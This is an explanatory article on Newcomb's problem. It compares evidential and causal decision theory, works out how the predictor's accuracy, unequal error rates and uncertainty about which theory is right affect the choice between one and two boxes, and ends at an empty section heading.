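# Facing an Imperfect Predictor in Newcomb's Problem: Switching One's Choice or Changing the Prediction

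## The problem and the two rules for choosing

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how people should choose when they are unsure of the outcomes. Someone may take one box or two. Before she chooses, a predictor predicts what she will do and, depending on the prediction, either puts a million dollars in one of the boxes or leaves it empty. Two principles that seem harmless in everyday decisions lead to opposite choices here, and after more than fifty years of debate, philosophers still disagree about which one to follow.

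William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem in 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend and, with Newcomb's permission, published the first discussion of it in 1969. He returned to it in 1974 and 1993 (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*). In a pair of lectures at Princeton, he asked his audience to decide what to do and to work out exactly what is wrong with the argument for doing the opposite (Nozick, 1991, *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*). Most of the later literature is about the second task.

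### The boxes and the order of events

One box is transparent and holds $1,000 (K). The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 (M) or nothing. The chooser can take only the opaque box, which philosophers call one-boxing, or take both boxes, which they call two-boxing. The predictor puts M in the opaque box if it expects her to one-box and leaves it empty if it expects her to two-box. She knows these rules, and the predictor knows that she does, but she does not know which prediction it made.

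| | Predictor expected one-boxing (opaque box holds M) | Predictor expected two-boxing (opaque box is empty) |
|---|---|---|
| **She takes one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **She takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

When the predictor is right, a one-boxer gets $1,000,000 and a two-boxer gets $1,000. When it is wrong, a one-boxer gets $0 and a two-boxer gets $1,001,000.

The events happen in this order:

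1. The predictor examines the chooser. In the version in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a demon scans her brain the night before, and she knows nothing about it at the time.
2. The predictor forms its prediction.
3. It puts M in the opaque box or leaves the box empty.
4. The chooser, with both boxes in front of her, thinks about what to do.
5. She takes one box or both, and keeps what is inside.

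Once the predictor has filled the opaque box or left it empty, nobody changes its contents. In the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb's Problem* (2019), for example, the boxes are already sealed when the chooser enters the room.

Nozick requires only that the chooser be confident enough in the predictor to think that it has almost certainly foreseen her choice. He gives no figure for the predictor's accuracy, but later writers usually do. The MIT notes use 99%, and the textbook uses 95%. This accuracy, R, is the probability that the prediction matches the choice. Unless an author says otherwise, R is the same for people who one-box and people who two-box.

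### Credence, expected value and dominance

A credence is a person's degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain.

The expected value of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A coin toss that pays $20 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of $10. Strictly, the calculation should use how much the money is worth to the person, and a second million may be worth less to her than the first. Nozick and the textbook both treat every dollar as equally valuable, which makes little difference to the problem.

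The conditional probability of a state S given an act A, written P(S | A), is the probability that S and A are both true divided by the probability that A is true. In the textbook's example, a student is 90% confident of passing an exam given that she studies, and 20% confident given that she does not. Passing is worth 1 to her if she has studied and 5 if she has not, while failing is worth −8 if she has studied and −2 if she has not. Weighted by the conditional probabilities, these values average 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying, so she should study.

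The same student might reason that she should not study, because she is better off not having studied whether she passes (5 against 1) or fails (−2 against −8). This reasoning is mistaken because studying affects whether she passes. The principle of dominance therefore applies only to states that the acts cannot influence. One act dominates another if it is better in every such state. A bettor who cannot affect a race can use the principle safely. If two tickets on the same horse cost the same, and one of them pays more if the horse wins and refunds a little if it loses, that ticket dominates.

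For the student, studying is both evidence that she will pass and a cause of her passing. But one event can be evidence for another without causing it, and a conditional probability measures only the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If it lands heads, that is some evidence that it will land heads next time, but the first toss doesn't affect the second. Similarly, the chooser's decision in Newcomb's problem is strong evidence about what the predictor did but has no effect on it.

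### Evidential decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that one should choose the act with the highest expected value given that one performs it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed its standard form, which Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out as a sum over the act's possible outcomes:

V(A) = Σ P(Oᵢ | A) · D(Oᵢ)

A is the act, each Oᵢ is a possible outcome, D(Oᵢ) is how desirable the chooser finds that outcome, and Σ means that the terms are added up. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who distinguished evidential from causal decision theory in a 1978 paper, described V as a measure of news value. An act has a high V if learning that one will perform it would be good news.

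Take the textbook's predictor, which the chooser is 95% confident in. Her credence that the opaque box is full is 0.95 on the supposition that she one-boxes and 0.05 on the supposition that she two-boxes. So:

V(one-boxing) = 0.95 × $1,000,000 + 0.05 × $0 = $950,000

V(two-boxing) = 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000

One-boxing has an expected payoff $899,000 higher than two-boxing. The difference shrinks as the predictor gets worse and reaches zero when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss, so EDT favours one-boxing only if the predictor is accurate enough.

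### Causal decision theory

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act with the highest expected value, counting only what the act brings about. Its formulas differ from EDT's in the probabilities that go into them. Gibbard and Harper, building on a suggestion that Robert Stalnaker had made in a letter of 1972, used the probabilities of counterfactuals, sentences of the form "if I were to do A, then O would happen". With an arrow for "if I were to do the one, the other would happen", the formula is:

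U(A) = Σ P(A □→ Oᵢ) · D(Oᵢ)

Let p be the chooser's credence that the opaque box holds M. Nothing she does now can fill it or empty it. So p is her credence that she would find M there if she took one box, and it is equally her credence that she would find M there if she took both. Then:

U(one-boxing) = p · M

U(two-boxing) = p · (M + K) + (1 − p) · K = p · M + K

Two-boxing is ahead by K, or $1,000, whatever the value of p. The accuracy of the predictor has dropped out altogether.

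Dorst objects to the derivation's assumption that p is the same in both lines. Suppose the predictor is right in nearly every situation close to the actual one. Then it seems true that if a one-boxer had taken both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen it and the opaque box would have been empty. If the formula uses such counterfactuals, U is higher for one-boxing. Gibbard and Harper need a narrower reading, which changes the act but keeps the earlier prediction fixed. Ordinary English allows both readings, so the formula is causal only once the narrower one is specified.

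David Lewis avoided resting the formula directly on sentences about which outcome would follow an act. His unit is the dependency hypothesis, a complete account of how the things the chooser cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. The expected value of an act is then its value under each such hypothesis, weighted by her credence in the hypothesis:

U(A) = Σ P(Hᵢ) · D(A and Hᵢ)

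(Lewis wrote K for these hypotheses, but this report uses H because K already stands for the $1,000.) Two of them matter in Newcomb's problem. One is that the opaque box is full, in which case taking it alone would yield M and taking both would yield M + K. The other is that it is empty, in which case taking it alone would yield nothing and taking both would yield K. The weights P(Hᵢ) are the same for both acts, so the calculation runs as before, and two-boxing again comes out $1,000 ahead.

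Lewis's version is more complex, but it gives better answers in cases of real chance. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, imagines someone who pays $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. There may be no fact about how the coin would land if she took the bet. In that case "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both untrue, so she should give each of them probability zero, and the simpler formula gives the bet an expected value of zero, the same as not betting. Lewis's hypotheses can instead specify the chances that each act would produce, which gives the bet an expected loss of $99.50. Gallow proves that the two formulas agree when it is settled what each act would lead to, as it is with Newcomb's boxes. In *Causal decision theory* (1981, reprinted 1988), Lewis suggested that causal theorists share one idea and differ mainly in emphasis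 and formulation.

Gallow writes in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* that under CDT an act is worth choosing to the extent that one expects it to promote valuable ends, and under EDT to the extent that it indicates them. Nozick had separated probabilities that reflect an act's influence from those that do not in 1969, but he later wrote that it had not occurred to him to build two complete theories on this distinction.

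### Which states count as independent

Dominance seems to favour two-boxing, since the lower row of the payoff table pays $1,000 more than the upper row in both columns. Whether this settles the choice depends on what it means for a state to be independent of an act. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* treats this as the only difference between the theories. A causal theorist requires that the acts have no causal influence on the states, and the columns of the payoff table meet that condition. An evidential theorist requires that the acts make no difference to the probability of the states. The columns badly fail this test, so for her the table has the same flaw as the student's.

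One can redraw the table with the columns "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". One-boxing then yields M or nothing, two-boxing yields K or M + K, and neither act dominates. An evidential theorist can accept these columns because the predictor's accuracy is the same whichever act the chooser performs. A causal theorist can't accept them because the prediction has already been made, so the chooser's act makes it right or wrong.

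### Changing the choice and changing the prediction

Suppose the chooser has leaned towards taking one box ever since she sat down, but at the last moment she reaches for both. Her switch moves her from the upper row of the payoff table to the lower, but it cannot change her column, because the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty. EDT and CDT agree on this. An evidential theorist who takes one box treats her act as evidence about which column she has been in all along, not as a cause of the money being there. A good predictor may also have foreseen the switch and left the box empty before she sat down.

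The prediction depends on what the chooser is like when the predictor examines her, including her habits, her intentions and perhaps a firm commitment to take one box. If she changes any of these beforehand, she may cause a different prediction and therefore different contents in the box. The causal formula also counts this effect, since the change comes before the prediction and helps cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a causal theorist can consistently approve of cultivating a disposition to one-box while holding that one-boxing itself is irrational. The chooser does not always have this opportunity, and in the textbook's version she never does, because the demon scans her before she has heard of the boxes.

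Switching from one box to two adds $1,000 to the payoff if the contents of the opaque box are held fixed, while changing the prediction from two-boxing to one-boxing adds $1,000,000 if the choice is held fixed.

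## Expected value as the predictor's accuracy changes

EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes when the predictor is no more accurate than a coin toss. Once the predictor is slightly more accurate than that, EDT recommends taking one box, while CDT still recommends taking both however accurate the predictor is. For someone who is unsure which theory is right, the choice depends on how accurate the predictor is and how much money is in the boxes.

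### Where EDT switches

For a predictor of accuracy R, the evidential values of the two acts are:

V(one-boxing) = R · M

V(two-boxing) = K + (1 − R) · M

One-boxing is ahead when R · M is greater than K + (1 − R) · M. Collecting the terms in M gives (2R − 1) · M > K, and so:

R > 1/2 + K/(2M)

For the usual sums, K/(2M) is 0.0005, so the switching point is an accuracy of 0.5005. Radford Neal (2026) derives the same figure in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*.

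| Accuracy R | One box | Both boxes | Which is ahead under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | Both boxes, by $1,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 | Neither |
| 0.55 | $550,000 | $451,000 | One box, by $99,000 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 | One box, by $199,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 | One box, by $799,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | One box, by $999,000 |

Each extra percentage point of accuracy adds $10,000 to the value of one-boxing and takes $10,000 from the value of two-boxing. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing even when the predictor is not very accurate. The philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price defend one-boxing because its average return is higher, and they assume a predictor that is right 95% of the time. As Neal points out, their argument applies equally well at 51%.

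Only the ratio of the two sums affects the switching point. Some writers make M just 100 or 10 times K, which gives a switching point of 0.505 or 0.55, perhaps because it is more plausible that each dollar is worth the same over a smaller range. Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024), in *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*, use $10 for the opaque box and $1 for the transparent one. Their predictor is 80% accurate, so taking one box has an expected value of $8 and taking both has an expected value of $3. At 55% accuracy, each choice would have an expected value of $5.50. If the transparent box held $900,000 and the opaque box could still hold a million, the predictor would have to be right more than 95% of the time for one-boxing to have the higher expected value. If the two sums were equal, one-boxing would not have the higher expected value even with a perfect predictor.

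These figures treat every dollar as equally valuable. A risk-averse chooser, for whom each further dollar is worth less than the one before, should use utilities instead. Write u(x) for how much x dollars are worth to her, with u(0) = 0. EDT then favours one box when:

R · u(M) > R · u(K) + (1 − R) · u(M + K)

Suppose another $1,000 on top of a million is worth almost nothing to her. The switching point is then roughly 1/(2 − u(K)/u(M)). William MacAskill (2014) reports in *Normative Uncertainty* that he would be about as happy with a guaranteed $1,000 as with a 1% chance of a million. For him, u(K)/u(M) is 0.01, so the switching point is about 0.503. Someone with an urgent debt might value $1,000 as much as an even chance of a million, and she would need a predictor that is right two times in three. So risk aversion raises the switching point, but not by much unless the small sum matters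 almost as much as the large one.

### Unequal error rates

A predictor may be better at recognising one-boxers than two-boxers, or the reverse. Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, writes the evidential values in a form that allows for this, using the probability that the opaque box is full given each act:

V(one-boxing) = P(predicted one | take one) · M

V(two-boxing) = P(predicted one | take both) · M + K

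Subtracting the lower line from the upper shows that one-boxing is ahead when:

P(predicted one | take one) − P(predicted one | take both) > K/M

With the usual prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, EDT favours one-boxing only if one-boxers are more likely than two-boxers to be predicted to one-box, by more than a tenth of a percentage point. If a predictor identifies every two-boxer but only one in a hundred one-boxers, EDT still favours one-boxing, which has an expected value of $10,000, compared with $1,000 for two-boxing. If a predictor always predicts one-boxing, it is right about every one-boxer, but the opaque box is always full, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more.

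One can also state the condition in terms of the predictor's accuracy with one-boxers and its accuracy with two-boxers. Giacopelli (2019), in *Studying Topology of Time Lines Graph leads to an alternative approach*, uses prizes of 10,000 and 1,000,000 euros and finds that one-boxing has the higher expected value when the two accuracies add up to more than 1.01. With K at $1,000, they must add up to more than 1.001. If they add up to exactly 1, the prediction is uncorrelated with the choice.

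A high overall success rate is therefore not enough. If 90 of every 100 choosers take one box, a predictor that always expects one-boxing is right 90% of the time, but its predictions are no evidence of who will take one box. The philosopher Isaac Levi objected in 1975 that if Newcomb's problem specifies only that the predictor is usually right, EDT lacks the information it needs to recommend a choice. Neal replies that it is natural to stipulate equal accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers, since this measures the predictor's skill rather than the mix of people it meets.

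Levi also noticed, as Schmidtz and Wright report, that "right 90% of the time" might describe the predictions rather than the choosers, so that 90% of the people expected to one-box do so, and likewise for two-boxing. Suppose the predictor expects 1,000 people to one-box, of whom 900 do, and 10 people to two-box, of whom 9 do. Then 900 of the 901 one-boxers find the million, as do 100 of the 109 two-boxers. EDT still favours one-boxing by about $80,000, roughly a tenth of one-boxing's lead when R is 0.9 for both groups.

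### Why CDT never switches

Under CDT two-boxing leads by exactly K, whatever the chooser's credence p that the opaque box is full.

The predictor's accuracy can still affect how much she expects to win. If q is her credence that she will end up taking one box, then:

p = q · R + (1 − q) · (1 − R)

With R at 0.9, someone who is 90% sure that she will one-box has a p of 0.82, so one box is worth $820,000 and both are worth $821,000. For someone who is 90% sure that she will two-box, p is 0.18, so one box is worth $180,000 and both are worth $181,000. The second chooser has good reason to envy the first, but the extra $1,000 gives each of them the same reason to take both boxes. At R = 0.5, p is 0.5 for everyone, and at R = 1, p equals q.

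Cavalcanti traces the disagreement between the theories to one term. If each H is a dependency hypothesis, the probabilities that the two theories assign to an outcome O of an act A are:

Evidential: Σ P(H | A) · P(O | A and H)

Causal: Σ P(H) · P(O | A and H)

An evidential theorist revises the probability that the box is full based on the act she is considering, while a causal theorist does not.

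Under CDT, a risk-averse agent should still take both boxes, but the advantage of doing so depends on how likely she thinks it is that the opaque box is full. An extra $1,000 is worth much more to her if that box is empty than if it holds $1 million, so the expected utility she gains by taking both boxes shrinks as she becomes more confident that it is full.

### Giving weight to both theories

In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick concluded that nobody should place absolute confidence in either dominance or evidential expected value. Schmidtz and Wright illustrate the point by changing the sum in the transparent box. Someone with absolute confidence in dominance would take both boxes even if that sum were one dollar, and someone with absolute confidence in evidential expected value would take one box even if it were close to a million. The second claim requires a more accurate predictor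 than the 90% accurate one in their own example, because at 90% EDT itself favours taking both boxes once the sum exceeds $800,000. With a nearly perfect predictor the illustration works, and most people would probably feel drawn to evidential expected value when the sum is very small and to dominance when it is close to a million.

Nozick proposed that people choose the act with the highest "decision value", a weighted sum of its causal and evidential expected values:

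DV(A) = W_c · U(A) + W_e · V(A)

W_c is the weight on CDT and W_e is the weight on EDT. In Newcomb's problem the causal part favours two-boxing by W_c · K, and the evidential part favours one-boxing by W_e · [(2R − 1) · M − K]. One-boxing has the higher decision value when the evidential part is larger. Dividing both by W_e · K gives:

(2R − 1) · M/K − 1 > W_c/W_e

The left side is EDT's lead divided by K, so it equals the last column of the table divided by $1,000. At R = 0.55 it is 99, so someone who gives CDT 99 times as much weight as EDT is indifferent at that accuracy and takes one box if the predictor is any better. At R = 0.9, even someone who gives CDT 798 times as much weight takes one box. With a perfect predictor the left side reaches 999, so someone who gives CDT at least 999 times as much weight as EDT takes both boxes at every accuracy.

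The sums in the boxes can also favor two-boxing. If the transparent box holds $900,000 and the predictor is 99% accurate, the left side is only about 0.09, so the chooser must give EDT more than 11 times as much weight as CDT to favor one-boxing.

In 1969 Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal, who defends two-boxing in such cases, thinks many people would take one box. He notes that Gallow and Ahmed both use a predictor that is right 90% of the time, although Nozick thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right. Both Nozick and Neal were guessing at how people would behave, but Nozick's guess fits badly with his own later formula for weighting CDT and EDT. If a person values every dollar equally, and takes both boxes at 60% but one box when the predictor is almost perfect, she must give CDT between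 199 and 999 times as much weight as EDT. It would be surprising if everyone who is ever willing to one-box fell within that range.

### Uncertainty about which theory is right

Nozick thought that both principles were legitimate and that each had some force. He did not intend his weights as degrees of belief. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, proposes instead that people should take account of their uncertainty about which theory is correct. He gives only brief reasons for this and concentrates on what would follow if it were right. In the version in his thesis, the chooser multiplies the value that each theory gives an act by her credence in that theory, then adds up the results. The arithmetic is the same as Nozick's, with credences in place of the weights. MacAskill thinks this is an improvement because, unlike Nozick's account, it explains where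 the weights come from.

In his thesis, MacAskill supports the idea with two cases, both with a perfect predictor. In the first, the transparent box holds a stick of gum, and if the predictor expected one-boxing, the opaque box holds a wish that would save a million children. In the second, the transparent box holds such a wish, and if the predictor expected one-boxing, the opaque box holds another wish and a stick of gum. MacAskill thinks one should clearly take one box in the first case and both in the second. EDT recommends one box in both cases and CDT recommends two, so neither theory alone gives both of his answers. A person with some credence in each theory would choose as he does, because in each case a million lives are at stake under one theory and only a stick of gum under the other.

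Perhaps people take one box in the gum case only because they can't quite believe that their choice has no effect on the contents. MacAskill replies that he would judge the case the same way if the lives of ten thousand children replaced the gum. But this rules out only very slight suspicions. Let c be the chooser's credence that the contents somehow respond to her choice, so that one-boxing would bring her M and two-boxing only K. CDT then favours one box when c · (M − K) is greater than (1 − c) · K, which simplifies to c > K/M. If K is ten thousand lives and M is a million, the threshold is 1%, so a causal theorist with a 2% suspicion of a trick would still take one box.

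MacAskill uses his approach mainly to argue against EDT. Given how he values money, a perfect predictor puts 99 times as much at stake under EDT as under CDT, and a 2% credence in EDT is enough to make him take one box. The appeal of one-boxing is therefore poor evidence for EDT. He suggests a fairer test, in which the opaque box holds $20 or nothing and the transparent box holds $10, so that each theory has $10 at stake. He used to consider himself a committed one-boxer, but he feels almost no inclination to take one box here. He begins to feel it only when the opaque box might hold twenty times as much as the transparent one, which by the formula above corresponds to a credence in EDT of about 5%. These are one philosopher's intuitions, and someone who still felt drawn to one box in the $20 case could use the same test to argue for EDT.

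The same kind of hedging can favour EDT. MacAskill et al. (2021), in *The evidentialist's wager*, consider an altruist who knows that other people make decisions much as she does, so her choice is evidence about theirs. Under EDT she counts the good their choices would do as well as the good hers would do, while under CDT she counts only the good she causes. They argue that she should follow EDT even if she thinks CDT is significantly more likely to be true.

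All these calculations add a number from one theory to a number from the other, and it is not obvious that the two are on the same scale. Dividing all of EDT's values by 1,000 would change none of its recommendations, but one-boxing's lead under EDT at R = 0.9 would fall from $799,000 to $799, and a chooser who gave the theories equal credence would switch to two-boxing. MacAskill answers that EDT and CDT agree about the many choices in which an act's evidential and causal probabilities are the same, and that these choices can set a common scale. For instance, both theories value a coin toss for $20 at $10, and dividing only EDT's figures by 1,000 would break this match. This seems a good answer here, since both theories start from the same outcomes and value them equally, which rival moral theories may not do.

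In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) defend the general rule of averaging over theories only when this is possible. One rival they argue against, "My Favorite Theory", needs no common scale because the chooser follows the theory she finds most probable. But under that rule, someone with 51% credence in CDT would take both boxes however large M was, ignoring a theory she thinks almost as likely.

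### A predictor that is never wrong

Neither theory treats perfect accuracy as a special case. When R is 0.9999, EDT values taking one box at $999,900 and taking both at $1,100, and raising R to 1 widens the gap by only $200. Under CDT, taking both boxes is still worth $1,000 more than taking one.

Many people nevertheless feel that certainty changes the problem. Nozick was a two-boxer, but according to Schmidtz and Wright, he found the case for taking one box compelling if the chooser knows that the predictor is never wrong. She can then rule out leaving with nothing or with $1,001,000, and seems to be choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Ahmed argues in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* that treating this case differently is irrational and that the temptation to do so is a known cognitive illusion. MacAskill similarly explains that people overvalue a sure thing, so going from 99%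 to 100% impresses them more than one percentage point should.

Schmidtz and Wright argue, against Nozick, that it matters why the predictor is never wrong. They imagine a predictor that has no million to give and always leaves the opaque box empty. The person who hands over the opaque box explains this to every chooser, so everyone takes both boxes and the predictor has a perfect record. But nobody has ever one-boxed, and anyone who did would get nothing. A perfect record therefore does not establish that R = 1 for one-boxers, which EDT's calculation requires.

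Neal sets the perfect predictor aside because he doesn't see how one could exist or how a chooser could be certain she had met one. So in practice, R = 1 is best treated as the limit of high accuracy. A perfect record might reasonably make a chooser suspect that her choice affects the box, and with the usual sums, a credence of just over one in a thousand that it does would be enough for CDT to favour taking one box. But a predictor that had been right 9,999 times in 10,000 would raise much the same suspicion.

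## When the quoted accuracy applies to you

A predictor's overall success rate is not enough for EDT to recommend a choice, as Levi objected in *Newcomb's many problems* (1975, reprinted 1978). This limitation matters most when nearly everyone makes the same choice.

Suppose that out of 10,000 choosers, 9,500 take both boxes and 500 take one. A constant predictor predicts that everyone will take both boxes. A skilled predictor examines each person and correctly predicts the choices of 95% of each group.

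| | Constant predictor | Skilled predictor |
|---|---|---|
| **Right about the 9,500 two-boxers** | 9,500 times | 9,025 times |
| **Right about the 500 one-boxers** | never | 475 times |
| **Overall record** | 95% | 95% |
| **Evidential value of one box** | $0 | $950,000 |
| **Evidential value of both boxes** | $1,000 | $51,000 |

Both predictors have the same overall record, but EDT recommends two-boxing against the constant predictor and one-boxing against the skilled one. To find out which she faces, the chooser would have to ask what was predicted for the 500 one-boxers. Neal quotes Robert Stalnaker's first reaction to Newcomb's problem, which was that a predictor could easily be right 90% of the time because almost everyone would take both boxes and it could safely predict that they all would. Stalnaker later accepted that he had been wrong about how people choose.

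A constant prediction is uninformative only to someone who knows what it is. Neal describes an "impersonal" version of the problem in which the predictor treats everyone alike, filling the opaque box if most people in the population would one-box and leaving it empty otherwise. The chooser knows that either 95% of people one-box or 5% do, and she has no idea which. If she thinks of herself as typical, her own choice is evidence about the majority. Starting from even odds, her credence that most people one-box, given that she does, is:

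(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95

So under EDT, taking one box has an expected value of $950,000, the same as with the skilled predictor, even though this predictor has never examined her. Its record would show that it was right about everyone who made one of the two choices and wrong about everyone who made the other. Her conditional probabilities depend on what she knows as well as on the predictor's record.

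### Whether the two arguments assume different games

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that the problem is underspecified in a deeper way, which no figure for the accuracy could repair. Benford, a physicist, had published several papers with Newcomb. They call the person who argues for one box Fearful and the person who argues for both Realist, and they write y for the choice and g for the prediction. Each reasoner breaks up the joint probability of y and g differently:

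Fearful: P(y, g) = P(g | y) · P(y)

Realist: P(y, g) = P(y) · P(g)

In Fearful's game, the predictor fixes P(g | y), which is how the prediction varies with the choice, and the chooser fixes P(y). If the predictor is accurate, she does best by one-boxing with certainty. In Realist's game, the predictor fixes P(g), and the chooser can set P(y) freely without changing P(g), so she does best by two-boxing with certainty.

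Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both games at once. Suppose the predictor is right with probability R whichever choice is made, as Fearful assumes, and the chooser takes both boxes with a probability z that is neither 0 nor 1. If Realist is also right, the odds of two-boxing must be the same after either prediction:

R · z / [(1 − R) · (1 − z)] = (1 − R) · z / [R · (1 − z)]

The terms in z cancel, leaving R² = (1 − R)², which is true only if R is 1/2. The two games therefore conflict at 51% accuracy just as they do at 100%, which is why Wolpert and Benford call the predictor's accuracy irrelevant. In their view, Newcomb's question has a definite answer once the game is specified.

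Accuracy doesn't affect whether the games are compatible here, but it does affect which choice Fearful should make. A longer version of *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* adds that Fearful should take one box if the predictor is accurate enough, which is the same threshold condition as before.

Neal replies that Realist's game throws away the defining feature of the problem, the predictor's skill. A two-boxer can accept in full that the prediction is statistically related to the choice. Take a predictor that is right 95% of the time and a chooser who is as likely to take one box as both:

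| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| **She takes one box** | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| **She takes both boxes** | 0.025 | 0.475 |

An evidential theorist and a causal theorist can agree on all four numbers in the joint distribution and still disagree about which probabilities should guide the choice. The evidential theorist uses the probability of a full box within each row, which is 95% for one-boxers and 5% for two-boxers. The causal theorist adds up the first column and uses the total, 50%, for both acts, so she values taking one box at $500,000 and taking both at $501,000.

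Wolpert and Benford also note that their analysis contains no time variable, so it would be the same if the predictor made its "prediction" after the choice, perhaps by watching. They count this as an advantage, but it seems to be a weakness. If the predictor watched the player choose and then filled the box, her choice would cause the contents, and CDT would recommend one box. Treating the two cases alike leaves out whether her choice causes the contents, which is the fact that divides the theories. Their proof does refute one careless argument for two-boxing, by showing that someone who accepts that the predictor is skilled cannot also claim that her choice is statistically independent of the prediction.

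### A predictor that sorts people into groups

To show where a real predictor's skill could come from, Neal, a statistician, designs one that bases its predictions only on what sort of person each chooser is. It might sort people into 16 groups by whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are shorter than 180 cm and have a brain larger than 1,300 cm³. These traits need not cause anyone's choice. Height, for instance, may be informative only because it is related to sex.

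Neal sets two conditions on the predictor's accuracy. First, to an outside observer, the predictor must be right with the same probability R about one-boxers and two-boxers, which rules out Levi's constant predictor. Second, after the chooser takes into account everything she knows when she decides, such as that she lives in Paris or has a headache, her own probability that the prediction is correct should still be R given either choice. This lets her use R in her own calculation. Neal allows small departures from R in both conditions.

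Let w be a group's share of the population, q the fraction of the group who would take one box, and p the probability with which the predictor expects one-boxing from a member of the group. The predictor meets the outside condition if:

Σ p·q·w / Σ q·w = Σ (1 − p)·(1 − q)·w / Σ (1 − q)·w = R

The sums run over all the groups. The left-hand fraction is the accuracy for one-boxers, and the middle one is the accuracy for two-boxers.

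Neal's main example divides the population into two groups. In the larger group, which has 80% of the population, 5% take one box. In the smaller group, 55% do. So out of every 1,000 people, 150 are one-boxers (40 from the larger group and 110 from the smaller) and 850 are two-boxers (760 and 90).

The obvious method is to predict whatever most of the group would do: two-boxing for the large group and one-boxing for the small one. This is right about 110 of the 150 one-boxers, or 73.3%, and 760 of the 850 two-boxers, or 89.4%. To bring the two figures together, the predictor has to expect one-boxing more often. It already does so for everyone in the small group, so it must sometimes do so for members of the large group, chosen at random. Each extra prediction of this kind gains a little accuracy with one-boxers and loses some with two-boxers. The figures meet when the predictor expects one-boxing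 from 13.9% of the large group:

| | Large group (800) | Small group (200) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **p** | 0.139 | 1 | |
| **One-boxers predicted correctly** | 5.5 of 40 | 110 of 110 | 115.5 of 150, or 77.0% |
| **Two-boxers predicted correctly** | 654.7 of 760 | 0 of 90 | 654.7 of 850, or 77.0% |

The highest equal accuracy that these groups allow is an R of 0.770. At that accuracy, EDT values taking one box at about $770,000 and taking both at about $231,000. A predictor that always predicted two-boxing would be right 85% of the time in this population. Its overall record would be better than that of Neal's predictor, but it would give EDT no reason to recommend taking one box.

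Equalising the accuracies can lead to odd predictions. In another of Neal's examples, 10% of people belong to a group in which 40% take one box, and everyone else takes both boxes. The best equal accuracy is then about 94%. To reach it, the predictor must predict one-boxing for about 94% of the group, although most of its members take both boxes. All the one-boxers are in this group, so predicting one-boxing for fewer of its members would miss too many one-boxers.

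More traits allow better predictions but make the rates harder to estimate. Twenty yes-or-no traits would produce over a million groups, and counting choices in each would take hundreds of millions of people. Neal suggests fitting a statistical model in which traits and choices interact only in pairs, which needs 231 parameters. The predictor could then sort people into a few bands by their estimated chance of one-boxing and measure the real rate in each band with a fresh sample. The measured rates would be sound even if the model was badly wrong.

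### What the chooser knows about her group

Suppose a member of the large group knows which group she is in and what its p is. She then gives the opaque box a 13.9% chance of being full, and her decision doesn't change that estimate because the prediction depended only on her group and a random draw. Her expected payoff is about $139,000 from one box and about $140,000 from both. A member of the small group who knows as much is certain that the box is full, and would get $1,000,000 from one box and $1,001,000 from both. Under both EDT and CDT, each should therefore take both boxes. The predictor is still right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers, but that figure doesn't apply to someone who knows her group and its p.

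Now suppose she does not know her group, perhaps because it depends on a gene variant or on the volume of her brain. Before choosing, her credence that she is in the small group is 0.2, its share of the population. But 110 of every 150 one-boxers come from the small group, so on the supposition that she takes one box, this credence rises to 0.733. Her credence that the opaque box is full is then:

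0.733 × 1 + 0.267 × 0.139 = 0.770

On the supposition that she takes both, her credence that she is in the small group falls to 90/850, or 0.106, and her credence that the box is full is:

0.106 × 1 + 0.894 × 0.139 = 0.230

The accuracy is again 0.770 for both choices. It applies to her because her choice is evidence of which group she is in, and her group determined the chance of a full box.

The same reasoning undermines a story that Viger, Hefer and Viger published in 2019 in support of one-boxing. A student faces an oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time and has asked her only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, and her classmates have just scoffed at a contestant for taking one box. She takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Neal points out that she could have predicted the box would be empty, because she knew what Cassandra had asked and what philosophy students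 tend to do. The 99% accuracy did not apply to her, and EDT would also have told her to take both boxes.

Between these extremes, a chooser may know her group but have little idea how its members choose, so her own decision is evidence about them. In Neal's calculations for an R of 0.7, she starts by treating every rate of one-boxing as equally likely in each of two groups, then excludes the combinations that would make an accuracy of 0.7 impossible. If the groups are the same size, nothing distinguishes them, and her probability that the prediction is correct is exactly 0.7. If one group has 80% of the population, the probability is 0.717 for its members and 0.631 for members of the other.

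### What the chooser knows about herself

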